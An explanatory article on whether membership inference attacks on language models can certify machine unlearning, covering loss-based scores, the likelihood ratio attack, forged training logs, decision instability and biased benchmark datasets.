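# Can membership inference attacks certify that a language model has forgotten something?

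## What membership inference measures and what it would mean to forget

A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing, from a model's behaviour, whether a given text was in its training data. Security researchers developed these attacks to show that trained models leak private information. Developers and auditors now also use them to check machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set.

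Suppose a developer trains a language model on a newspaper's articles, the newspaper objects, and the developer runs an unlearning procedure to remove them. The developer then offers as proof that a membership inference attack on those articles now does no better than chance. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes this kind of evaluation, which treats a failed attack as a sign of successful removal, and argues that it can miss "shallow unlearning", where the model retains the data but appears to have forgotten it. Whether the newspaper should accept the proof depends on what the attack measures and whether it could detect the articles before unlearning.

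### Loss, and a game with a coin

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a text is the average over all positions of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the passage as a whole has probability 0.01 and the loss is 1.15. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

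Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment lowers the average loss on a small batch of training texts. A step on a batch containing our passage might raise the four probabilities to 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.8, which brings the loss down to 0.80. Later adjustments for millions of other texts may undo much of that gain, leaving the loss somewhat lower than it would have been if the same model had been trained without the passage. An auditor can measure the model's actual loss but not what it would have been without the passage. The actual loss alone doesn't show whether a text was in the training data, since a nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model and a page of serial numbers has a high one even in a model trained on it.

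The simplest attack ignores this difficulty and classifies every text with a loss below some threshold as a member, meaning it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out a game for measuring how well such an attack works. A challenger trains a model on texts drawn from a larger pool, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a text from the training data or a fresh text from the same pool, a non-member. The attacker may query the model and must then say which kind of text it received, which a random guess would get right half the time.

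Both kinds of text must come from the same pool, or the game may measure differences between the texts instead of whether the model was trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every training text, and no other text, begins with "The quick, brown fox jumps". An attacker can then win nearly every round without using the model.

An attack usually produces a membership score, which the attacker compares with a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Suppose four members have losses of 2.1, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, and four non-members have losses of 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.7.

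| Flag every text with a loss below | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 3.1 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 100% | 75% |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member has the lower loss in ten of the sixteen possible member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 10/16, or 0.625. An attack that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

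Averages like this can hide how much an attack reveals about individuals. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is useless. So even an attack that does "no better than chance" on average over a newspaper's whole archive may pick out a handful of articles without error.

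### What unlearning aims at

The forget set is the data that the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Producing this reference is simple but usually far too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and a developer may receive deletion requests every week.

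Exact unlearning guarantees a model from the same distribution as one retrained without the forget set. One scheme splits the training data into separate portions and trains a model on each. Deleting a text then requires retraining only the model whose portion contained it. Approximate unlearning, which Hayes and colleagues call inexact, starts from the finished model and modifies its weights, for instance by training it to have a higher loss on the forget set, or by training it further on the retain set in the hope that the forget set's influence fades. These methods take little compute, but most come with no guarantee.

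A smaller family of approximate methods does offer one. The definition compares distributions because training is random: two runs on identical data, with different starting weights or a different order of texts, end in different places. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the standard version. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure produces and R the model that a reference procedure produces from the retain set alone, both random. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

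Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no observation of the model can be more than about 1.1 times as likely under one history as under the other, so no attack, however clever, gets far. With ε = 50 the permitted factor is about 5 × 10^21, and the guarantee is empty.

### Membership, memorization and extraction

A text is a member if it was in the training data, even if it left almost no trace in the model. Memorization is a property of the model itself. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a model as having memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction occurs when a user intentionally and successfully prompts the model to reproduce training text. Because extraction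 works only through prompts, it reveals some of what a model has memorized and may miss the rest.

The largest experiment on whether texts that are easy to detect are also easy to extract found no correlation between the two. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pre-trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. This let them run one of the strongest known attacks, which uses models trained with and without each text to learn how the score behaves in either case. The attack beat chance, although its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Because its success did not track extraction, a drop in membership scores cannot replace a test of whether the model still reproduces the articles.

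### Four claims an audit may make

The statement that data is "in the model" covers at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. Newspapers, developers and regulators tend to treat them as one.

Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a text needs to bound the false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, formalize this by imagining that the developer has collected a dataset containing the text and flips a coin to decide whether to drop the text before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer dropped it. To reject that hypothesis, the accuser must show that training runs without the text would rarely produce a score that points to membership as strongly as the one observed. Nobody outside the company can repeat those runs for a commercial model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude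 that an ordinary attack cannot support the accusation. They accept three kinds of evidence whose error rate one can bound or safely treat as negligible: a response to a canary (a randomly chosen text that the owner planted in the data beforehand), a response to a watermark, and verbatim output too long to be coincidence.

Showing that a developer *never* trained on a text is harder, because most members also produce weak scores. In a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, a very high loss can still be good evidence that an example was never in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on an image classifier, all of the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members, while only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members. After unlearning, a high loss is very weak evidence, because several unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the forget set.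 A credible denial has to rest on training records and some way of checking them.

A developer may instead claim that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one. Supporting this claim requires a comparison with retrained references or a mathematical guarantee of the (ε, δ) kind. The claim doesn't cover what the original training data contained. It also has to specify what access the observer has to the model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines one version for an observer who holds the weights and another for one who can only send queries. A researcher who downloads the model might well detect a difference that a customer using an interface can't.

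Many complainants want nobody to be able to get the text, or its content, out of the model any more. The direct evidence for this is a determined attempt at extraction that fails, and it covers only the methods tried. Retraining the model without the text does not guarantee it either. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing training data from suppressing output and argue that neither achieves the other. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it, because the model has learned the format from other numbers. The paper also gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can produce Mickey Mouse even though its only training images of him are personal photographs. Conversely, an output filter can block every recital of an article without changing the model's weights.

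So a model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. The result given to the newspaper in the opening case is, at best, evidence about indistinguishability, but the newspaper could easily take it as a promise that the model will not reproduce its articles.

### Why finding nothing proves so little

Suppose an attack flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members. If it flags an article, the odds that the article was in the training data go up by a factor of 20. If it does not, the odds are multiplied by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, which is only weak evidence that the article was not in the training data.

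A negative result does become stronger evidence when it covers many articles. If that attack were run on a hundred articles that the model still holds, and its errors were independent, it would flag about twenty on average. It would flag none only about once in five billion trials. Real errors are not independent, because articles from one newspaper resemble each other, so the true probability is much higher. A negative result is evidence only because the attack has been shown to detect about 20% of members.

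The attacks commonly used on language models often lack this ability. Wang and colleagues tested six of them on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and training order are public. They used a checkpoint from partway through training, with texts seen before it as members and texts seen after it as non-members, which keeps the two groups alike. Across five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, even though nothing had been deleted. Certain kinds of text, particularly computer code, may be easier to detect, and the stronger attack of Hayes and colleagues in 2025 did better, though it required enormous amounts of computation. But a developer using a popular attack could easily have measured an AUC of 0.51 on the newspaper's articles before deletion and 0.50 afterwards, even if the unlearning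 procedure had done nothing.

Every audit of forgetting must therefore first show that the attack detects the forget set in the original model, by a margin well outside the statistical error. Otherwise, the attack's failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of forgetting. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods and metrics, applies the same check to twelve metrics by measuring how well each one separates models trained with the target knowledge from models trained without it.

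A positive result before deletion is necessary but not enough, because the unlearning procedure may have destroyed the signal the attack relies on while leaving other traces of the text in place. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this is the normal case. According to their proof, unlearned examples occupy different positions from true non-members in the model's feature space, its internal representation of inputs, so an example can stop looking like a member without looking like one the model never trained on. Hayes and colleagues (2024), in their work on inexact unlearning, conclude that an attack on an unlearned model should compare "forgotten" examples with "never present" ones, and that the failure of an attack much weaker than the best possible one is little evidence that the unlearning worked.

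The sound way to use these attacks is to try to refute a claim that a model has forgotten something. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an auditor that trains and unlearns repeatedly, guesses each time which batches of data were in the forget set, and converts its success rate into a lower bound on ε. On image data and Shakespeare's text, methods without guarantees frequently produced lower bounds above 50 or 60, which clearly refute the claim that they forget. Certified methods produced very small bounds, which are consistent with forgetting but don't prove it. Any proof lies in the mathematics behind the certificate. The auditor also needs to run the developer's training procedure many times, which a newspaper will not be able to do.

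### Is forgetting a property of the model at all?

A deeper objection to the developer's proof would apply even to a perfect attack. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights could arise with or without a given text, and that the weights therefore cannot establish that a model has forgotten the text.

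Each training step averages the adjustments computed from the texts in one batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer could use this to remove a disputed text from a training log, which they call forging. Suppose the developer has kept a complete log of the weights at every step and the batch that produced the next ones. For each batch that contains the disputed text, the developer searches the remaining data for a batch that would have produced almost the same step, and swaps it in. The new log ends at exactly the same weights without including the disputed text, and every step in it can be reproduced within a small tolerance. Thudi and colleagues prove that suitable substitutes exist under fairly general conditions, and they construct some for standard models and datasets.

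If the same weights could result from training with or without the text, then a definition of unlearning that requires only that the weights *could* have come from the retain set is useless, because the original model already meets it. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built with borrowed bricks. If one friend asks for a brick back and another has lent an identical one that is still in the box, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. Training data for language models can contain similar duplicates, such as a wire story that dozens of newspapers reprinted. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. A developer can show that it ran a particular procedure, and an outsider can check that it did.

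Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest recomputations of a training step differ because of hardware noise. Existing forgeries missed the true step by more than that, often by several orders of magnitude, so a careful verifier would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows theoretically that, under a mild condition on the data, random sampling is extremely unlikely to find a working substitute. These findings help anyone who inspects training logs, but they do not cover true duplicates or help someone who has only the finished model.

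Evidence about the process also has limits. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that the developer carried out the unlearning computation, with defences against known forging methods. The proof covers only the computation the developer chose to present. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that proving deletion to a user is impossible in general, because a dishonest company can always keep a secret copy.

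One reply to Thudi and colleagues is that a data subject may not care about the history of the weights. Garg and colleagues define deletion as leaving the system in exactly or very nearly the state it would have been in had the person never handed over the data. Brimhall and colleagues apply a similar idea to models, where unlearning succeeds when no efficient observer can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. If that holds, such an observer could have learned or done the same things with a model that never used the articles. The newspaper would then seem to have no further privacy complaint about the model's behaviour.

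This reply seems right about privacy, but it is closer to Thudi and colleagues' position than it first appears. Indistinguishability relates two distributions of models, so it too is a property of the procedure, and testing the one model the developer has released cannot establish it. The standard is also hard to meet. Brimhall and colleagues tried four published unlearning methods on a small image classifier and could distinguish the results of all four from retrained models. And a model can meet the standard perfectly while still reproducing an article word for word if duplicates of the article remain in the retain set.

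Indistinguishability also gives the newspaper nothing it can check. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes that unlearning should leave a signal that a user could use to verify the deletion by comparing the original and unlearned models. It finds that none of eleven existing methods combines such a signal with good forgetting, preserved performance and resistance to membership inference. This is difficult partly because a signal that lets the newspaper confirm that its articles were in the forget set will also reveal to everyone else that they were once in the training data, unless the developer restricts who can read it.

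## Choosing a membership score and adjusting it to each text

To test a claim of forgetting, an auditor first has to choose a membership score. The simplest is the model's loss on the text with its sign reversed, but this mostly reflects how predictable the text is. Researchers have proposed several corrections that need little compute. Another correction, which needs much more, is to train other models with and without the text and measure what loss to expect in each case.

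### Scores that need only one model

Here p_t is the probability that the model assigns to the t-th token of a text given the tokens before it, and L(x), the loss on text x, is the average of −ln p_t over its tokens. In every row of this table, a higher score means the text looks more like a member.

| Score | Formula | How it allows for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −L(x) | It doesn't |
| Zlib | −L(x) / z(x), where z(x) is the size of the compressed text in bytes | By how well the text compresses |
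| Neighbourhood comparison | average of L(x′) over altered copies x′, minus L(x) | By the loss on similar texts |
| Min-K% | average of ln p_t over the k% of tokens with the lowest p_t | By ignoring the easy tokens |
| Min-K%++ | average of (ln p_t − μ_t) / σ_t over the k% of tokens where this value is lowest | By the model's uncertainty at each position |

Zlib is a common compression program. A page that repeats one line a hundred times has a low loss in any model. It also compresses to very few bytes, so dividing by z(x) lowers its score. Since L(x) is an average per token while z(x) grows with length, the auditor should compare passages of similar length, or long ones will look like members.

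Neighbourhood comparison checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a text than to altered copies of it, which another language model can produce by swapping a few words for plausible substitutes. If an article contains "resigned on Tuesday" and the model assigns a much higher probability to that wording than to "resigned on Thursday", the model may have trained on the article. The method needs many extra queries for every text.

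Min-K% relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, and that training on the text makes some of them more probable. In the four-token passage from the previous section, one training step changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss fell by 0.35. With k set to 50, the Min-K% score rises by 0.69, from −1.84 to −1.15, because it averages only the two least likely tokens, where all the improvement occurred.

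Min-K%++ corrects the actual token's ln p at each position by subtracting μ_t and dividing by σ_t. These are the mean and standard deviation of ln p over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the actual token had a probability of 0.1. If the model gave the other 0.9 to a single alternative, the corrected value is −3, because that alternative was nine times as likely as the actual token. If the model instead spread the 0.9 evenly over ninety alternatives, the corrected value is +3, because the actual token was ten times as likely as any of them. Plain Min-K% treats the two cases alike. The correction requires the full list of probabilities at every position, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

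### Why easy text looks like seen text

Suppose text A is a routine weather report and text B is a list of chemical names. Over many training runs, the loss on A averages 1.9 when A is in the training data and 2.0 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. The averages for B are 4.2 and 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The auditor measures a loss of 1.92 on A and 4.3 on B.

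A threshold of 3.0 flags A and misses B, and it would almost certainly have done so whatever the training data contained. Any threshold high enough to flag B will also flag A, whether or not the model was trained on A, because the two texts differ in difficulty by 3.0 while training changes the loss by at most 0.8.

Overall accuracy can make an attack look better than it is. On Carlini and colleagues' image classifier, the loss attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, but it was no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

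The corrected scores reduce the problem only to the extent that their proxy for difficulty is accurate. A nursery rhyme compresses about as well as other verse of its length but has a much lower loss, so the zlib score will tend to flag it as a member. Neighbourhood comparison has similar trouble with an article that contains a famous quotation. If the model learned the quotation elsewhere, changing a word of it makes the text less probable, whether or not the article was in the training data.

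All five scores are normally used in a population attack, which applies one decision rule to every text. A per-example attack fits a separate rule to each text, which requires estimating the loss the model would have had on that text if it had been trained the same way without it.

### The likelihood ratio attack, step by step

Carlini and colleagues get this estimate by training more models. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) compares two hypotheses, that the target model came from training runs that include the text and that it came from runs that don't. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test at any given false positive rate compares the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for all of a neural network's weights, so LiRA uses only the loss on the text as evidence.

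1. The auditor collects a pool of texts that includes the ones to be tested, and trains reference models on random halves of it. With 128 models, each text is in the training data of about 64 and absent from about 64, so one set of models serves the whole pool.
2. For each text, the auditor measures the loss in every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models trained with the text and one from models trained without it.
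3. The auditor fits a normal distribution to each group. That takes four numbers per text: the means μ_in and μ_out, and two standard deviations.
4. The auditor measures the loss ℓ in the target model and divides the height of the "with" curve at ℓ by the height of the "without" curve.
5. The auditor flags the text if this ratio exceeds a threshold, which is set so that only a chosen share of known non-members exceed it.

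When both groups have the same standard deviation σ, the ratio is

Λ = exp( [(ℓ − μ_out)² − (ℓ − μ_in)²] / 2σ² ).

For text A this is exp(0.30), or about 1.35. For text B it is exp(6), or about 403. So the evidence about A is very weak, while B, which the global threshold missed, is very likely a member. If half of the candidate texts were members, the probability of membership would be 57% for A and 99.8% for B. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, the probability for B would drop to about 29%.

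The ratio of 403 also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal curve. The observed loss on B is 3.5 standard deviations below the "without" average, and 64 reference models would almost never produce a value that extreme, so the curve's height there is an extrapolation. If the true distribution has a fatter tail, the real ratio could be far smaller. This is a good reason to set the threshold on known non-members, as in step 5, rather than take the ratio literally.

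An offline version of LiRA uses only models trained without the text and measures how unusual the observed loss would be for such a model. A loss as low as the one on B would occur in about one in 4,300 training runs without the text, and a loss as low as the one on A in about one in five. The auditor can therefore test an article that arrives after the reference models are finished, provided none of them was trained on it.

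The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) is a variant that needs less compute. It divides the target model's signal on the text, such as the probability it gives the text, by the average signal from the reference models. It then computes the same ratio for a large set of ordinary texts from the same source. The score is the share of these ordinary texts whose ratios are lower than the tested text's by at least a chosen factor. Because the ordinary texts provide part of the comparison, RMIA can run with only one or two reference models. But with 10,000 ordinary texts, the score is too coarse to usefully distinguish false positive rates below about one in 10,000.

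Both attacks assume that the target model went through ordinary training. An unlearned model belongs to neither group of reference models, so an adaptation called U-LiRA adds a group of models that trained on the text and then unlearned it.

### How well LiRA works on language models

The largest test of LiRA on language models is the study of over 4,000 models mentioned earlier, which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later revised as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained GPT-2-style models on C4, a public collection of web pages. The training sets ran to about 50 million texts, while earlier studies of such attacks used fewer than 100,000.

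Hayes and colleagues first checked how many reference models the attack needs. On a model with 140 million parameters, going from 8 to 64 models trained with each text raised the AUC by 7.6%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. They settled on 128 reference models in total, half trained with each text and half without. They then attacked models of different sizes, each trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter.

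| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The uneven pattern across model sizes is hard to explain. Hayes and colleagues suggest that chance differences between training runs contribute, and the rule for matching data to model size may too. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, detection improved steadily with size. An auditor therefore can't assume results on a small model will carry over to a large one, and commercial models are far larger than any in the table.

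Repetition makes a much bigger difference. On a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the full training set. Training the model on half as many texts, twice each, raised the AUC to 0.744 with the same amount of computation. But at very low false positive rates, the second pass brought no significant gain. On a 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, and close to 1 after thirteen. So an attack that works well on a model trained many times on the forget set may fail on texts that a model saw only once during pre-training.

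Duplicates in the data show a model the same text more than once, as repeated passes do. Hayes and colleagues removed about 4% of C4 as near-duplicates and found almost no change, with an AUC of 0.680 against 0.683. That result is an average over all texts, most of which had no duplicates to begin with, so it doesn't rule out a large effect on a wire story that many newspapers carried.

The attack tended to detect training texts more easily when they came late in training, were longer or had distinctive vocabulary. An auditor may therefore detect one of a newspaper's articles but miss another, even though the developer trained on both and has deleted neither.

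The study also compared LiRA with RMIA. With four reference models of each kind, RMIA had the higher AUC, at 0.643 against 0.594. With 64 of each, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 against 0.658. LiRA was also slightly better with only one or two of each, which counts against the view that RMIA is the natural choice with very few reference models. RMIA did better in an offline comparison on a 10-million-parameter model.

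### Detection and extraction

Hayes and colleagues' finding that detection does not track extraction comes from the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores in a 140-million-parameter model. For each text, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the surest members, the highest probability of extraction was about 0.0067. For most of them it was around 10^−44 or lower, so the model would in practice never reproduce them. LiRA was also wrong about 287 of the 1,000, which weren't members.

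This is good evidence that a model can retain a detectable trace of a text it cannot recite. It is weaker evidence about large commercial models, because the model in this experiment was small and read each text once, which left very little to extract. The two measures might be linked in a model that has memorized many texts.

### What a coin-flip decision does to a certificate

A certificate about a single document depends on one decision, whereas an AUC describes performance over many texts. Hayes and colleagues measured how reproducible such decisions are. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the batch order. They then attacked every copy with the same 128 reference models, setting each copy's threshold on its own non-members.

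The AUC hardly varied between copies, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007, but the decisions on individual texts varied a great deal. The researchers measured this with a flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen copies lead to different decisions about the same text. If the attack flags a text in a share θ of the copies, the text's flip rate is 2θ(1 − θ), which is 0 when all the copies agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The researchers counted a decision as a coin flip if between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies led to a flag, a split that a standard statistical test cannot distinguish from fair coin tosses.

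| FPR | TPR | Members with coin-flip decisions | Share of true positives that were coin flips | Share of true positives with a flip rate of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 15.4% | 42.2% |
| 1% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 33.5% | 67.8% |
| 2% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 38.2% | 74.3% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 81.5% |

A flip rate of 0.4 or more means the attack flags the text in 28% to 72% of the copies. At an FPR of 1%, about two thirds of the correct detections were of texts with flip rates this high. Decisions about non-members were much steadier, partly because the researchers set each threshold on non-members. At an FPR of 2%, only about 0.03% of non-members had flip rates this high.

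Hayes and colleagues distinguish two claims about an attack's decision on a text. The descriptive claim is that the attack correctly flagged the text in one particular model, and the inferential claim is that it would usually do so again if the developer repeated the training. They argue that when the inferential claim fails, a positive decision is about as informative as a coin toss.

That seems too strong. Suppose the attack flags an article in half of the training runs that include it and in one in a thousand of the runs that don't. A flag then multiplies the odds of membership by 500, even though another run might well not reproduce it. But the flip rate doesn't measure how often the attack flags the article in runs that exclude it. The auditor's threshold fixes only the average false positive rate over non-members, and the rate for a particular article could be much higher. In the unstable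 case that Hayes and colleagues plot, the "with" and "without" curves overlap heavily, which suggests that a flag on such a text may indeed be weak evidence of membership.

Instability weakens a negative result more than a positive one, and a certificate of forgetting relies on a negative result. If the attack misses an article in half of the runs that include it, a failure to flag the article only halves the odds that the model still holds it. An auditor with one model can't tell whether the attack misses the article half the time or nearly always. Even a stable decision isn't reassuring, because stability can mean that the attack misses the article consistently. At an FPR of 1%, about 35% of members had a flip rate below 0.1, but the table implies that the attack consistently missed the great majority of these.

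A before-and-after comparison has the same weakness. The attack may flag an article in the original model but not in the unlearned one, even if the article was not forgotten. If the decision on that article is a coin flip, retraining from scratch on exactly the same data, article included, would produce the same change half the time. Unlearning may introduce less random variation than retraining because it starts from finished weights. The auditor can check by running the same unlearning procedure on the original model with unrelated texts as the forget set, and counting how often the decision on the article changes.

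An attack's results also depend on its own random choices. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) tested several instances of the same attack, built with the same auxiliary data but different random choices, on a fixed set of 30,000 examples. At an FPR of 1%, the best attacks together caught about five times as many members as a single instance did. For most attacks, fewer than 50 members were caught by every instance, and fewer than 10 at an FPR of 0.1%. Hayes and colleagues expect LiRA to behave similarly, but estimate that a comparable test would take 16,384 reference models.

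*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls well below the near-perfect published levels when models are trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, thresholds come from reference models instead of the target's true labels, and few of the candidate texts are members. The scores still rank members above non-members better than chance, and most of the instability is at the very top of the ranking. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts, but not to identify a small set of certain members from a single run.

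An auditor can use LiRA to test whether a few hundred articles as a group still score higher than they should. For a single article, the auditor can defensibly report only the likelihood ratio, plus the flip rate if the auditor has the resources to measure it. Certifying that "this document is no longer in the model" would go far beyond what the method can show.

### When reference models are too expensive

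LiRA is too expensive for a large commercial model. At the $100 million estimated for GPT-4, 128 reference models would cost almost $13 billion. A reference model trained on all the developer's data except the newspaper's articles is the retrained reference, so a developer who can afford to train one could release it instead of using approximate unlearning. LiRA makes more sense for testing an unlearning method on small models, or on models where only a short, cheap round of fine-tuning involved the forget set.

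One way for a developer auditing its own model to save compute is to use a checkpoint saved before the model reached the articles as a single "without" model, and score each article by how much its loss fell afterwards. The model's general improvement will also have lowered the loss on unrelated articles of the same kind, so the developer should subtract that typical drop. However, one checkpoint doesn't show how much the loss varies between training runs, and Hayes and colleagues note that attacks with a single reference model lose precision.

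An outside auditor might use another company's model that predates the articles. The difference in loss then reflects every difference between the two models, including their size and the rest of their training data. The auditor could also train reference models on a guess at the developer's data, but these would not be samples from the developer's own training process, and Zhang and colleagues require such samples for a sound false positive rate.

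An auditor could also use a better score that needs only the target model. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post by the browser company Brave, describes one such attack, CAMIA, which combines several signals from the model. On scientific papers and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the TPR from 20.11% to 32.00% at an FPR of 1%. It processed 1,000 texts in about 38 minutes on one graphics processor. An auditor should be cautious about these results because even the starting TPR is far above the 1% expected by chance, while popular attacks on a Pythia model of the same size did no better than chance in the carefully matched comparison described earlier. Some of the difference may come from the choice of comparison texts.

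If the auditor only needs to know how exposed a model is overall, the model's losses may be enough. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) predicts LiRA's success rate from the losses of known members and non-members. In some models, training gives nearly all the difficult training examples a low loss, so almost every example with a high loss is a non-member. The number of high-loss examples then accurately predicts how many members LiRA would identify. Where training has a weaker effect, the AUC of the plain loss attack is the better predictor.

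Such an estimate could help a developer decide whether a full LiRA audit is worth running, but it can't identify which articles the model still retains. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) addresses the harder problem of estimating the risk for individual examples. The model-level estimate may also be least useful for language models trained on each text only once. For these models, the AUC of the loss attack is often so close to 0.5 that it can hardly distinguish a model on which LiRA would reach 0.55 from one on which it would reach 0.70.

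## Choosing comparison texts that differ only in membership

The coin-flip game draws members and non-members from one pool, but an auditor of a finished model rarely has such a pool. The newspaper's articles are in the training data, and the auditor has to find other texts that aren't. If those texts are newer, come from another source or were processed differently, an attack can succeed by detecting that difference. Its result is then weak evidence of whether the model trained on the articles or has forgotten them.

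### The classifier that never queried the model

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for attacks on language models, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of a model trained between those dates may include the first group but can't include the second. But pages about events nearly always mention a year, so an attack could separate the two groups by date without detecting membership.

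In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well an attacker could identify members from the texts alone. They first guessed "member" whenever the latest date mentioned in a text was before 2023. This rule flagged 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. It flagged 94.7% of members at the same false positive rate. The best published attack, Min-K%++, flagged 43.2%, even though it had access to a model's probabilities.

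A blind baseline is a classifier that separates members from non-members by their text alone, without querying the model. Das and colleagues built one for each of eight published datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
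| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins are tiny, but the blind baseline only has to match the attack. If a classifier with no access to the model does as well as the attack, the attack's score is no evidence that the model leaks anything. The attacks may still have detected some real trace of training, but these datasets can't show it.

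Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached the same conclusion with six datasets. On WikiMIA, their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.99, and the words it relied on most were years such as 2014 and 2023. They counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on collections of this kind, which other researchers had used to judge whether unlearning worked.

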